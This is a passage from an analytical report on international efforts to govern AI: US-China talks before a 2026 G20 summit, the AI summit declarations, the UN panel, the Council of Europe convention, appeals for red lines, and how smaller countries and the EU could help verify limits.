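The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The organisers list "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but in connection with innovation (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported in July that America was trimming the formal agenda, which makes a wider G20 agreement on AI safety less likely.

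Trade will probably dominate the bilateral meeting too. The leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side, and their tariff truce runs out on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, expects the two sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. On AI, the obvious unfinished tasks are to define the minimum guardrails and to list the incidents that each side must report.

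### Summits, the United Nations and one binding convention

Governments have also discussed AI in much larger groups. In 2023 at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including America and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration commits nobody to specific action, but it showed that governments with very different politics could agree on how to describe the danger.

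At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies rather than governments made the commitment that came closest in the series to a limit on development. Sixteen developers, including one from China, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. However, each company sets its own threshold and can raise it if it fears falling behind competitors, and no government can enforce the promise.

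The focus then shifted away from safety, a word the organisers had dropped from the summits' title after Bletchley. About 60 countries endorsed the statement of the 2025 Paris summit, which dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, but America and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including America and China, endorsed a declaration largely about sharing AI's benefits. More governments have joined as the commitments have become less demanding, so the growing number of signatures is poor evidence that the world is closer to limiting unsafe AI development.

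In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy, while the Dialogue gives every member state a place to talk. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. In the Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

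The panel might matter more than its modest powers suggest. When two governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, a scientific body that both trust could narrow the gap, much as climate scientists gave governments a common account of warming. But a report will not persuade an American government that objected to the panel from the start, and the panel covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the uses that rivals fear most.

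The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only treaty on this list. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

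The convention would hardly affect a dangerous training run. It does not apply to national defence, and members need not apply it to research and development before release unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Each member may either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. These terms may be good enough for the convention's purpose, which is to prevent discrimination and other abuses, but a state could comply fully while one of its companies built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

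| Agreement or process | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch understanding, 2024 | No | America and China | No, only one military use |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | America and China | No |
| Shenzhen pledge on military AI, as Bessent describes it | No published text | America and China | No, only military use |
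| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | 28 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | 16 developers at first | Only above limits the developers set themselves |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | About 60 countries, without America or Britain | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | 88 countries and organisations | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | All UN members, for non-military AI | No |
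| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, once a country ratifies it | Countries that ratify it, without China | No, it largely exempts research |

China presents itself as a supporter of global rules, and in July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. China risks little by calling for them as long as America refuses, so nobody yet knows whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. According to Roytburg, China is also courting other countries with open-weight models. That policy is hard to reconcile with a promise to prevent misuse, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

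### Appeals for limits

Some scientists and public figures have asked governments for much more than these texts contain. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

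In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, and to enforce the bans. Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

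Less than a month before the red-lines deadline, governments have no such agreement. On nuclear command, America and China are already close to what the signatories want, because neither wants to let a machine control its nuclear weapons. A ban on self-improving AI would require far more of them. It would apply to laboratories where AI already does much of the research, and officials would have to decide how much help from an AI counts as the AI improving itself.

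Timing is also a problem. If the red line is a model's *ability* to copy itself, a developer that tests for it after training may already have crossed the line. Governments could solve this by banning training runs above a certain size, as MIRI proposes, or by requiring evidence before training that a model will not cross the line. Either would turn a short prohibition into the kind of detailed treaty that the appeal's signatories hoped to reach by simpler means.

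Appeals can still change what politicians think voters want. The signatures alone are weak evidence of what voters want, because people who sign petitions are not typical of the public and signing requires no sacrifice. A government that imposed limits would be asking citizens to give up some growth, and perhaps to accept the risk that a rival might cheat.

### What other countries could do

Countries without frontier AI developers have shaped arms control before. Ireland began pressing the UN for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before the superpowers signed the NPT. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, an international group of experts started to work out how seismometers could reveal secret nuclear tests. The group ran trials for almost two decades, so negotiators had a tested design for the monitoring network when they wrote a comprehensive test ban in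 the 1990s. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

The trusted computing centre in which inspectors would rerun parts of a training log doesn't exist, and sensors that detect training from a chip's power supply haven't been tested against a determined opponent. A group of smaller countries could play a role like Sweden's in arms control by paying to build the centre and test the sensors now, with Chinese and American scientists taking part, without waiting for Trump and Xi to define a guardrail. Some of the necessary expertise already exists. Nine governments and the EU have been comparing ways of testing models through a network of safety institutes since 2024, but China is not a member.

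Several countries also control technology or facilities that the leaders need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC, and South Korea to two of the companies that make fast memory for AI chips. Inspectors would need these countries' consent to follow chips from the factory. Malaysia, Singapore and others host data centres that foreign companies rent, so their governments could require data centre owners to know who is training what. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, which limits their independence, and Beijing would be unlikely to regard a chip register that they ran as neutral.

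The European Union can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act requires any company that supplies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the company is based. The threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, and the Act lets companies exceed it. But the Act already holds American and Chinese developers to the same rules under the same regulator, which no agreement between their own governments does. Developers can avoid these rules by keeping a model out of Europe or using it only internally, and the Act doesn't cover AI that governments build for their armed forces.
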